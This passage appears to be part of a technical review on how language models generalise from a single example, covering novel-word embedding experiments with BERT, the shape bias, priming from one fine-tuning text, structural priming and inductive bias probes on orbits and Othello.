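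They then froze all of BERT's weights except the embeddings of the two new words, and trained it to predict those words in these sentences. Training could therefore only position the new embeddings relative to those of words BERT already knew, and couldn't teach BERT anything new about English grammar.

The test sentences had a gap for a noun, as in "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___", or for a verb, as in "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". BERT was correct if it gave the new word that fit the gap a higher probability than the other new word, even if both probabilities were low. A model that always favoured the same new word would score 50 per cent.

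Kim and Smolensky made a set of 400 test sentences for each of the six pairings of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They used half of each set to decide when to stop training and the other half for the final test. Accuracy was significantly above chance for all six pairings, but it was 88.1 per cent for nouns against verbs and only 67.3 per cent for nouns against adverbs.

### One example and many exposures

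BERT received one distinct example of each new word, but it needed an average of 51 passes over the two sentences to reach these scores. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, started at 5, whereas rates for fine-tuning BERT are usually below 0.0001. With the optimiser that Kim and Smolensky used, the first update moves every number in an embedding by about the learning rate, so here by about 5, which is a huge step. The researchers concluded that BERT does not make the rapid inferences that English speakers often make after one exposure.

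The choice of stopping point also helped. The researchers used 200 sentences to stop training when the new words generalised best, although these sentences never changed the embeddings. The 88.1 per cent therefore shows how well a word can generalise from one sentence when researchers use known correct answers to choose the stopping point.

Kim and Smolensky repeated the experiment four times with other reserved tokens, and the scores varied with the tokens they chose. None of these tokens had occurred in BERT's training, so the variation must come from their random starting embeddings. Results from a single pair of tokens therefore reflect both what BERT has learned about nouns and where the two embeddings started. Each pairing of categories also had only one pair of training sentences, so an unhelpful sentence could make a whole category look hard to learn.

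Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, controlled both the number of exposures and the starting embedding. They trained a small Transformer and an LSTM on 80 million words of French Wikipedia, then gave them new nouns. Each new noun's embedding started as the average of the embeddings of two existing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as *bague* (ring, feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). They checked which gender the models initially favoured for each new noun, and chose ten nouns for which the models favoured the feminine and ten for which they favoured the masculine.

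They then made a single update to the embeddings, using between one and ten sentences. In one condition, the sentences showed the noun after *le* or *la*, and the models were tested on whether they then preferred the masculine or feminine form of an adjective, such as *vert* or *verte* (green). Both models chose the matching form after one or two sentences, so a model can assign a new word to a category without dozens of examples. However, accuracy was lower for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, even after ten sentences. A single *la* normally tells a fluent speaker that a noun is feminine, so a prior in favour of masculine nouns should hardly affect the answer after that. The remaining bias suggests that one update to the embeddings gives the article less weight than a fluent speaker would.

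Sukumaran and colleagues also gave a one-example test to 25 native French speakers, who showed a masculine bias too and did not excel at the task. The models may learn by a different mechanism than people, though. Training on the new noun could also change the embeddings of other words, and in the Transformer it changed the embedding of *le* even when *le* was not in the training sentences. Some of the apparent learning about the new noun may therefore be a change in how the model uses gendered words in general. Kim and Smolensky's design rules this out, because only the new words' embeddings could change.

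When the example is in the prompt, the model sees it only once. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3 8B this way on Kim and Smolensky's sentences, with the made-up word "dax" in place of the new word. They measured the probability of each test sentence after the noun example and after the verb example. The model chose the right category in 64 per cent of cases, averaged over all the pairings. Kim and Smolensky's six scores average 79 per cent, but the two experiments differ in the model and scoring method as well as the number of exposures.

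Wang, Jiang and colleagues then trained Llama-3 on a task called Minnow. The model read several sentences that used the same word, replaced by a placeholder, and learned to predict another sentence that used it. Each set of sentences concerned a different word, so the model was practising word learning in general. It then scored 83 per cent on the grammar test, which it had not trained on. Training changed only the embeddings of two tokens, the placeholder and the sentence separator, so the rest of the network could already do most of what the higher score required. The string "dax" may have hidden this ability, since a pretrained model can associate a made-up word with a meaning because of its spelling.

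Minnow also improved the definitions the model gave after seeing a word in a single sentence. In one example, a collector inspects an antique watch and calls it a "swiz", to the seller's disappointment. The trained model defined the word as something that isn't genuine, which includes the fakery but misses the intent to deceive. A correct definition of a real word is weaker evidence than a correct choice of category for a made-up one, because the model may have seen the real word in training.

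### A category or one similar word?

Kim and Smolensky noted that BERT could pass their test without using a category. Training might place the new word near a single known noun, such as "task", and BERT would then use the new word wherever it would use "task". Language models do seem to generalise from a single stored word. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) describes GPT-2 producing "quackdom". The ending "-dom" is rare, so the model is unlikely to have learned a general rule for it. But its training data contained "hackdom", along with 61 words containing "hack" that also appear in the data with "quack" in its place. The researchers consider an analogy with "hackdom" the more plausible explanation, though they can't exclude a rule.

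*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the nouns that GPT-J forms from made-up adjectives with the predictions of two models, one that applies rules and one that draws analogies with stored examples. Where similar adjectives nearly all take the same ending, both models predict that ending, so the comparison can't show which one GPT-J is more like. Adjectives in "-ive" are more informative because some take "-ity" and others "-ness", as in "productivity" and "attractiveness". For "pepulative", the rule-based model chooses "-ity" because its most reliable rule adds that ending after "-tive". An analogy could give either ending, depending on which existing adjectives "pepulative" most resembles. The researchers conclude that GPT-J generalises by analogy.

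Kim and Smolensky proposed checking whether a whole region of BERT's embeddings would pass their test, or only isolated points. Misra and Kim (2023) ran such a check in *Abstraction via exemplars?*. They first repeated the training and reduced the embeddings to the two dimensions in which they varied most. The new words moved towards known words of the right category, wherever they started. Misra and Kim then skipped the training and picked random points from the area that each category's known words occupied in this two-dimensional space. They turned these points back into full embeddings and assigned them to 20 new words per category. The table compares their results with Kim and Smolensky's, in per cent correct.

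| Pair of categories | Embedding trained on one sentence | Embedding sampled from the category's region |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1 | 81 |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3 | 70 |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1 | 80 |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7 | 87 |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2 | 93 |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3 | 89 |

The three pairs that include adverbs have the lowest scores after training but the highest with sampled embeddings. BERT can therefore treat a new word as an adverb if its embedding is in the right place. The low scores after training probably mean that Kim and Smolensky's procedure, given only one sentence, often failed to move the embedding there. Without the sampled embeddings, the low scores could be mistaken for evidence that BERT has no clear category of adverbs.

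The sampled embeddings also count against the idea that a new word must copy one particular known word. Only two numbers determine each embedding, so it can carry little of what distinguishes "task" from thousands of other nouns. But a new word may still work because it resembles many known nouns at once. Misra and Kim accept this and argue that categories and stored examples don't have to be competing explanations. They think BERT's weights hold a compressed summary of the words it has seen, and that this summary produces behaviour that looks like the use of a category. As with the invented taxonomies, the results are consistent with both the use of a category and graded similarity to its members.

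Newer models might be able to describe what a trained embedding means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, also freeze a model and train only the embedding of a new word, but they use a set of examples that share a feature, such as flattery or wrong answers. The model can then describe the new word's meaning in English. If this also worked after a single sentence, the description might show whether the model had learned "some noun" or something close to "task". The description could be wrong, so it would still need checking against the model's behaviour.

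### New nouns and new verbs

A noun's category also determines where it can appear in related sentence structures. If paint is something one sprays, it can be the object in "I sprayed the paint onto the door" and the subject in "The paint was sprayed onto the door". *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) tests whether BERT and two related models make this kind of connection for new nouns. The researchers used "thax" for things that people spray or load and "gorx" for the places where they put them. They trained only the embeddings of these two nouns, using 12 sentences with the same verb and structure. They then tested the models on eight verbs and 78 sentence structures, including passives and questions.

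The models were fairly successful, although they did somewhat worse when the order of the nouns differed from the order in training. The embedding of "thax" became more like those of mass nouns, which name substances, and the embedding of "gorx" became more like those of nouns for countable objects. The models had apparently used their knowledge of "spray" and "load" to represent the general kind of thing each new noun named. As in Kim and Smolensky's experiment, the researchers used additional sentences, including passives, to decide when to stop training. The high scores therefore don't show how well the models would have done if only the 12 training sentences had been available to the researchers.

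A new verb was much harder. In the second experiment, the models trained on 288 sentences containing an invented verb that went with particular kinds of subject and object. They applied these preferences to yes-or-no questions, which keep the subject before the object, but often failed to apply them to passives, which reverse the order. Someone who learns that doctors "blick" letters knows that letters are blicked by doctors, even without having met the passive. In passives, the models instead tended to predict the same kinds of noun in the same order as in the training sentences.

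This difference limits what the success with nouns shows. A model can use the new noun "thax" in a passive by relying on what it has already learned about passives of "spray", but to use a new verb in a passive, it needs a link between active and passive sentences that doesn't depend on the verb. The models date from 2018 and 2019 and were small by today's standards, so newer ones may well have learned that link.

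### Which comes first in training?

A trained model can have both general categories and knowledge of individual words, and checkpoints from its training might show which it learned first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, examined this in 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small. They used familiar verbs, so the study did not test generalisation from one example. One class, with verbs such as "give" and "sell", takes recipients after "to", as in "gave it to the family". Another, with verbs such as "go" and "walk", takes destinations, as in "went to the airport". At each checkpoint, they recorded the model's predictions for the word after "to the" for each verb and measured how much these predictions differed between each pair of verbs.

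GPT-2's predictions began to differ between the two classes 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs within a class. For two other classes, with verbs like "speak" and "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Jian and Manning also compared GPT-2 with a simple model that only counted which words followed each verb. In that model, differences between individual verbs appeared first, so they concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards learning abstractions early.

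Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, challenged this conclusion by simulating learners that have no categories at all. One of these learners keeps a separate count of the words it sees after each verb, and nothing it learns about one verb affects another. Its estimate of the probability that word t follows verb v is

(count of t after v + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of words observed after the verb, V is the size of the vocabulary, and a larger k makes each observation change the learner's predictions less. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and the learner has seen ten words after a verb. If k is 0.01, a word that appeared once gets a probability of about 0.05, roughly 100 times that of a word that never appeared. If k is 1, the same word gets a probability of only about 0.002, twice that of an unseen word.

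When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs came first in at least 98 per cent of runs. When k was 1, they came first in 17 per cent of runs, and differences between classes came first in 70 per cent. The same kind of memoriser can therefore produce either order, depending on k.

This happens because the researchers detect the two kinds of difference in different ways. They count a class difference as soon as enough verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are. They count a difference between individual verbs only once the average distance within the classes exceeds 0.01. Suppose a cautious learner's predictions are still nearly uniform, with typical distances of 0.004 within a class and 0.006 between classes. The class difference can already pass its test, but the differences between individual verbs can't be detected until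 the distances grow.

These simulations show that we can't infer from the order of the two differences whether GPT-2 is a memoriser. Testing the checkpoints with a new word would be more informative, because Houghton and Kapatsinski's learners would fail Kim and Smolensky's test at any stage of training. Such a learner's records of known nouns never affect how it treats a new one, so it would not prefer "blick" in a noun gap where it had not already seen "blick". A checkpoint that passed would have to be using what it had learned about other words, though it could again be relying on similarity to many nouns instead of a separate category.

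### The shape bias

Grammar narrows a noun's meaning but doesn't determine which objects it names. Children tend to extend a new object name to things of the same shape, a preference called the shape bias. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found that two- and three-year-olds extended new nouns to objects that matched in shape, even when they differed in size or texture. Experience can strengthen this bias. In 2002 Smith and colleagues reported that 17-month-olds who spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape then used shape to extend the names of new objects.

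Besides learning that balls are round and blocks are square, these children had learned a second-order rule, that things with the same name usually have the same shape. Goodman called such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis. This rule makes a single example much more informative, because a child who sees one round "zull" can expect the next to be round too.

Charles Kemp and colleagues turned this idea into a Bayesian model in 2007. The model learns a number α that is small when each category has mostly one shape and large when shapes vary within categories. After one zull with shape s, the probability that the next zull has the same shape is

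(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

where β is the proportion of all objects that have shape s. With ten equally common shapes, β is 0.1. If α is 0.005, the probability is above 0.99, but if α is 0.78, it is only 0.61. The same single example therefore leads to different predictions, depending on what the learner has concluded from other categories.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small Transformers learn such a rule from text. Cacioli trained models with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters from scratch on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three made-up adjectives stood for shape, colour and texture. The data covered 32 kinds of object, and objects of the same kind shared a shape but varied in colour and texture. Kemp's model estimated α at 0.005 from these data. When Cacioli changed the data so that which feature was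 stable depended on the kind, the estimate rose to 0.78.

For trained nouns such as "blicket", the Transformers always chose the right shape over a wrong one. For new nouns, they chose the right shape in 51 to 52 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. Cacioli concludes that they stored the examples without learning the second-order rule, but the main test can't detect that rule. The models had never seen the new nouns, and nothing in the test showed what shape a "zull" was. A model that had learned that all zulls share a shape would still have to guess which one, so it too would score 50 per cent.

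In a smaller test, Cacioli gave the models one example of a zull in the prompt. The average rank of the right shape among the options improved from 5.65 to 4.28, still far from the first place that the second-order rule would predict. When Cacioli asked about a different new noun after the same example, the rank was almost as good, at 4.33. The example had therefore made its shape word more likely whatever the noun, much as language models repeat a property from a premise.

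The untrained embeddings make this control hard to interpret. The models represented the new nouns almost identically, with a cosine similarity of about 0.999 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The difference reappeared when Cacioli gave the new nouns embeddings from trained nouns. A model that can't distinguish "zull" from another new noun will extend the shape to both, even if it has learned the second-order rule. The low rank is still evidence against a strong shape bias in these models. A better test would first train the new noun's embedding on one sentence, as Kim and Smolensky did, and then check whether the model extends the noun's shape more than its colour or texture.

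The training sentences may also have encouraged a shortcut, as the models apparently relied on the sentence pattern more than on the noun. In another version of the data, some kinds had a stable texture instead of a stable shape. For these kinds, the models were right in 98 to 100 per cent of cases when tested with the sentence pattern from training, but in only 14 to 24 per cent when tested with the noun alone. Ordinary text is much more varied than these training sentences, so this result is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

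### New names for pictures

Allen and colleagues had already used photographs to show that vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, lean towards shape. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared such models with people. They created pictures of 90 objects, including familiar ones such as a chair, mixtures such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and invented ones. They then changed each picture step by step, for instance by removing parts, deforming the shape or altering the colour or texture.

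In the main comparison, people and models saw the original picture, labelled with a made-up name, and one changed version of it. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that both pictures could have that name. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings, and the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ratings from both people and models fell most when the changes added or removed parts, and also clearly when they deformed the shape. Colour changes had little effect on most models.

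This pattern looks like a shape bias, but a steeper fall in the ratings doesn't prove that shape matters more to the model, because removing ten parts may alter a picture far more than ten steps of colour change. The experiments with children compare the features directly, since each child decides whether a name goes with an object of the same shape or one of the same texture.

The models extended the names further than people did. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average ratings were below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. By the last step, people rated completely invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings hardly depended on the kind of object.

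Tür and colleagues checked whether a general tendency to agree might explain the high ratings. They gave Qwen2-VL, one of the five models, 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects and asked whether both could have the same new name. The model most often answered 3, but in 30 per cent of cases it answered 6. Its high ratings for changed objects therefore partly reflect a tendency to agree and can't be taken as evidence of a broad concept. o1-mini's tendency to say no causes the opposite problem in the number game. Subtracting the ratings for unrelated objects from those for changed ones would give a fairer comparison with people, but it would require both kinds of rating from every model and from the participants.

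In a separate task, the models saw the named object among four other captioned pictures and then had to name the changed version themselves by completing its caption. They used the made-up name most often for invented objects and least often for familiar ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to call a familiar object by its ordinary name, even though the prompt had given it a new one. Children show a similar reluctance to give a second name to something they can already name. So if a chair is called a "blomwich", the one-example probe measures competition from the word "chair" as well as how far the model extends the new name.

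## One text in fine-tuning: where the change spreads

Kim and Smolensky changed only the embeddings of their new words, but ordinary fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for every text. Training on one sentence therefore changes the probabilities of many other sentences. An experimenter can use the pattern of these changes to measure how the model generalises from that one example. This method doesn't use yes-or-no questions, so a bias toward answering "no" can't hide the result.

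### What one training step does to other texts

For a small step, a three-line calculation gives the size of the change. Let a be the text the model trains on and b some other text. The loss L on a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a lower loss means a more probable text. The gradient g is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. One step of gradient descent with step size η moves the weights from w to

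w′ = w − η gₐ

If the step is small, the loss on b changes by about its own gradient times the change in the weights:

L_b(w′) − L_b(w) ≈ g_b · (w′ − w)

Putting the first line into the second gives

L_b(w′) − L_b(w) ≈ −η (gₐ · g_b)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient for a is (3, 1), and η is 0.01. A text with the gradient (2, −1) has an inner product of 5 with a, so its loss falls by 0.05 and its probability rises by about 5 per cent. A text with the gradient (−1, 3) has an inner product of zero, so its probability stays the same.

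The inner product thus measures how alike two texts are for one model at one point in its training. It is also symmetric, so to first order, training on a changes the log probability of b as much as training on b changes the log probability of a. A single small step therefore can't produce an asymmetry like the one people show between mice and bats, at least in log probabilities.

The same formula applies to the one-layer image network from the second section. The inner product of its gradients on two images is the inner product of the images times the inner product of the network's errors on them. This is why training on one image didn't change the network's outputs on images perpendicular to it.

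Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change after each one. Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales each weight's update separately. The formula is therefore a guide to where a change will begin to spread, and we need experiments to find out where it ends up.

### Vermilion sand

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested 1,320 short texts by inserting them one at a time into a model's training. Each text led up to one of 12 keywords: three colours (mauve, vermilion and purple), three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from plain facts to falsehoods, fantastic stories and randomly shuffled words.

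The researchers replaced one of the eight passages in each training batch with the same text, for 20 consecutive batches of instruction training or 40 batches of Wikipedia text. They then restored the original model and did the same with the next text.

They tested each model on openings from the keyword's theme, such as "The color of sand typically is" for the colours, and calculated two scores:

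priming = average over test openings of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

memorisation = (probability of the keyword in its own text after training / probability before)

One of the texts told a strange story about hurricanes and ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". When Sun and colleagues tested the models on openings from other themes, such as countries or jobs, the keyword's probability also rose, but much less.

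The priming score averages ratios, so a single opening can dominate it. If a keyword's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 after one opening and stays at 0.02 after another, the score is about 500, even though the model is still unlikely to write the word after either opening. The keyword did appear more often in text sampled from one of the models.

A text primed its keyword more when the keyword was more surprising. Of the eight measurements Sun and colleagues took before training, the keyword's probability in its own text best predicted priming. Priming occurred mostly when this probability was below about 0.001. The researchers found the same relationship in two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-trained version of PaLM 2, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the relationship.

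A word that already has a probability of 0.1 after a test opening can rise at most tenfold, and this ceiling could explain part of such a relationship. But the relationship also held among the 110 texts for a single keyword, which all have the same ceiling because they share their test openings and starting probabilities.

### Why surprising words spread further

Raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 changes its natural logarithm by 11.5, while raising it from 0.1 changes the logarithm by only 2.3. A surprising text may therefore need larger weight changes, which would also affect more of the related openings. Sun and colleagues tested this over the first five training steps. Priming rose with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and the researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

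The one-step formula can't explain the threshold either. In the output layer, the pull towards the keyword is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the keyword's probability. This factor is 0.999 at the threshold and 0.99999 for a word a hundred times less likely, so the pull in a single step is almost the same for both.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether surprise causes priming by changing the texts. They took the four texts that had primed each keyword most, 48 in all, and rewrote them so that related words came before the keyword. For example, a sentence about a vermilion banana first called it a bright red-orange. The rewrites made the keyword less surprising and reduced priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. Selecting the texts with the most priming exaggerates the fall, because some of them will have scored high by chance. However, simple rewrites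 of the same texts reduced priming less, so chance probably does not explain the whole fall.

In another experiment, the researchers undid the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes after training and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96 per cent while memorisation stayed largely intact. Priming fell by about 70 per cent in Gemma and 50 per cent in Llama. A model can therefore store the same text with much more or less spread, depending on which weights change. The training procedure affects the amount of spread, as does the model's earlier knowledge.

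### A concept of colour or a more probable word?

The contrast between themes shows that the models treat openings that call for a colour as alike in some way. This is weak evidence for a concept, because the models might be grouping colours, sentences where a colour word fits, or only sentences that contain the word "color", which appeared in the hurricane text and all the test openings.

The output layer alone could produce much of the effect. A language model turns everything it has read so far into a vector h, and the output layer uses this vector to score every possible next word. Suppose the model trains on a very improbable word after context a. For the same word after context b, the output layer contributes

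(hₐ · h_b) × (a number between 1 and 2)

to the inner product of the gradients, provided that the word is very improbable there too. The word therefore becomes more probable after every context whose vector resembles that of the training context. "The color of sand typically is" and "associated with the color" probably have similar vectors, since both make a colour word likely. No belief about sand, joy or the colour red has to change.

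Sun and colleagues measured only the keyword and left synonyms and related words to future work. If training on the hurricane text had changed what the model predicts about colours, "scarlet" and "red" should also have become more likely. If it had only made "vermilion" easier to produce, they should have gained little probability, or even lost some to "vermilion". The test openings could also leave out the word "color", as in "The sand on this beach looks", or use it where no colour name fits, as in "The color printer is". A model that groups sentences by meaning should make "vermilion" more likely after the first opening but not the second.

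### Adaptation to sentence structure

Researchers had already used a small amount of extra training to measure similarity between sentences. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, took the idea from experiments on people, who tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. They trained language models on 20 sentences with the same structure, then measured how much this lowered the surprisal (negative log probability) of 50 other sentences. The only words the two sets shared were function words and a few modifiers.

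The study covered five kinds of relative clause, such as "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country". For comparison, it included sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause, such as "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country". The researchers tested 75 LSTMs that differed in size and training data.

Sentences that were surprising to begin with improved more, whatever the models had adapted to. The gradient formula suggests why. An inner product is large when two gradients point in similar directions, but also when they are merely long, and surprising sentences tend to have long gradients. Prasad and colleagues therefore fitted a line that predicted the improvement from the initial surprisal, and subtracted this part:

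adaptation effect = fall in surprisal − β × (initial surprisal − average initial surprisal)

where β is the slope of the line. After this correction, every structure helped new sentences of its own kind more than sentences of other kinds. Relative clauses of one type also helped those of other types more than they helped the matched sentences without a relative clause. The researchers concluded that the networks kept track of abstract properties of sentences. Surprisingly, this ability decreased with more training data, and the researchers found no evidence that it made the networks better at matching verbs to their subjects.

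Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the test with learners that couldn't be using sentence structure. One was a model that only counts sequences of up to four words. For six of the seven structures, it still adapted more to the trained structure than to the others. The phrase "that the" may be enough to produce this effect for some of them, because it is common in one type of relative clause and never occurs in another. They also adapted the original LSTMs to sentences with their words in random order, then tested them on intact sentences. Again, six of the seven structures showed the effect.

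Both baselines had smaller effects than the LSTMs, and neither reproduced the whole pattern. The word-counting model grouped the sentences without relative clauses but not those with them, while the scrambled training did the reverse. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and word meaning together produced the LSTMs' larger effect. Sentence structure may have contributed too, but Prasad and colleagues had not set a minimum effect size that would have ruled out the baselines. The same weakness affects any probe that measures only where a change spreads, because two texts can share a direction in the weights for many reasons at once.

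Newer studies reduce the number of examples to one by putting the sentence in the prompt. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven open models a sentence such as "A professor gave a paper to a student" and had them complete another that began "The student sent the". The models reused the first sentence's structure, and did so more often when the second sentence repeated a noun from the first. The increase was larger in relative terms for the rarer structure ("sent the teacher a letter"), but larger in absolute terms for the more common one ("sent the letter to the teacher"). A ratio, which Sun and colleagues used, can therefore rank the same two effects in the opposite order from a difference.

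### Many small datasets

An experimenter can also fine-tune copies of a model on many small datasets, rather than follow one text, and look for what the copies' answers have in common. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe. It tests for a world model, which they define as a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. In the board game Othello, for instance, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board position. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

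The researchers gave every state a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled inputs and recorded its answers for other inputs. They then started again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all. Two scores summarise the answers:

respecting states = chance that two inputs with the same state get the same answer

distinguishing states = 1 − chance that two inputs with different states get the same answer

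Suppose there are four test inputs, where a and b lead to one state and c and d lead to another. Four datasets label the two states 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. A learner that groups b with c and d instead of with a gives a and b the same answer in only two of the datasets, and c and d the same answer in all four. It therefore respects states in 6 of 8 comparisons. Among the pairs with different states, a gets the same answer as c in two datasets and the same answer as d in two, while b gets the same answer as c and d in all four. That makes 12 matches in 16 comparisons, so the learner's score for distinguishing states is 1 − 12/16, or 1/4.

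| Learner | Respecting states | Distinguishing states |
|---|---|---|
| Groups a with b, and c with d | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Groups b with c and d | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gives all four inputs the same answer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guesses separately for each input | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither score is enough alone, because a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score for respecting states, and one that guesses at random scores as well as the ideal learner for distinguishing them. The ideal learner gets 0.50 for distinguishing states because two states receive the same label by chance half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

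### Orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. Because the states are continuous, the researchers compared distances between the model's answers instead of counting how often the answers matched. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

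They also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Then they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the model's predictions. The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and doesn't depend on distance. A simple learner that had access to the true state recovered the correct law every time.

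In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force on it at ten of those times. The prompt didn't say that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor, but these are 2025 models and the test covered only five solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those of distant ones, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. When Liu and colleagues examined the published model, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its embedding had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit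 became four blurred clouds. A network can hardly calculate distances, and therefore forces, from positions represented this badly.

Liu and colleagues then used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. With a long context, the network fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions, as Kepler had done. With only the most recent positions available, it represented the forces instead. The original result still holds for the original model, but it doesn't show that Transformers in general fail to learn Newton's law from orbits. The new result is about what the network represents internally, whereas the probe tests what it uses when it learns something new.

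### Lattices and Othello

In the simpler lattice experiment, something moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions, and its current position is the state. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on such sequences. All of them learned to predict only legal moves. Their scores for respecting states and for distinguishing them were high with few positions but fell as the number grew. With five positions, the Transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on these two measures, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

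The networks also predicted legal Othello moves more than 99 per cent of the time. The table gives their Othello scores with and without this pretraining. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning on a more natural task, deciding which colour has more pieces on the board.

| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, pretrained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, pretrained | Majority task, untrained | Majority task, pretrained |
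|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6 | 90.1 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6 | 93.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1 | 97.0 |

For the Transformer, pretraining left the first score unchanged and lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group positions by their legal next moves, since pretraining rewards only those. To test this, they calculated the second score separately for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The pretrained Transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same moves and 0.63 on the others, so it was more likely to confuse positions that allow the same moves. All five types of network showed this difference, both on the lattice and in Othello. The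 models did use this grouping, but the probe identified it only because the researchers had thought to test for it.

The results on the majority task are harder to reconcile with the scores. Pretraining raised the Transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent, although by the two scores its bias towards the board had become weaker. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better scores do better on new tasks. They combine the scores into one ratio, the first divided by 1 minus the second, and report correlations of up to 0.97 with performance on the majority task and two similar ones, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations for accuracy from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, apart from rounding, but the signs are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. The untrained RNN, with a ratio of about 23, contributes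 most to this, but the correlations stay negative without it.

Random labels may be part of the problem, because the labels of two positions that differ by one piece are as unrelated as those of any other two. A network that represented the board well but gave similar outputs for similar positions would score lower on distinguishing states, although the same tendency would help it predict which player has more pieces. The probe therefore measures a bias towards treating each position as a separate item, which is narrower than a bias towards using the board.

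Other studies show that Othello networks do represent the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed a published Othello network and found that a simple linear classifier could tell from the network's internal activity whether a square was "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with 99 per cent accuracy. The classifier was much less accurate when the categories were "black", "white" and "empty". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers altered this representation and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. A network can therefore use its representation of the board to predict moves without using it to extend arbitrary labels.

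The scores also depended on the number of examples. When Vafa and colleagues gave the pretrained Transformer 10 labelled Othello inputs instead of 100, its score for respecting states rose from 0.70 to 0.86, while its score for distinguishing them fell from 0.62 to 0.36. With 500 inputs, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. With fewer examples, the network evidently gave more inputs the same answer. A one-example version of the test might therefore measure little except this tendency, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

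### The same information in the prompt

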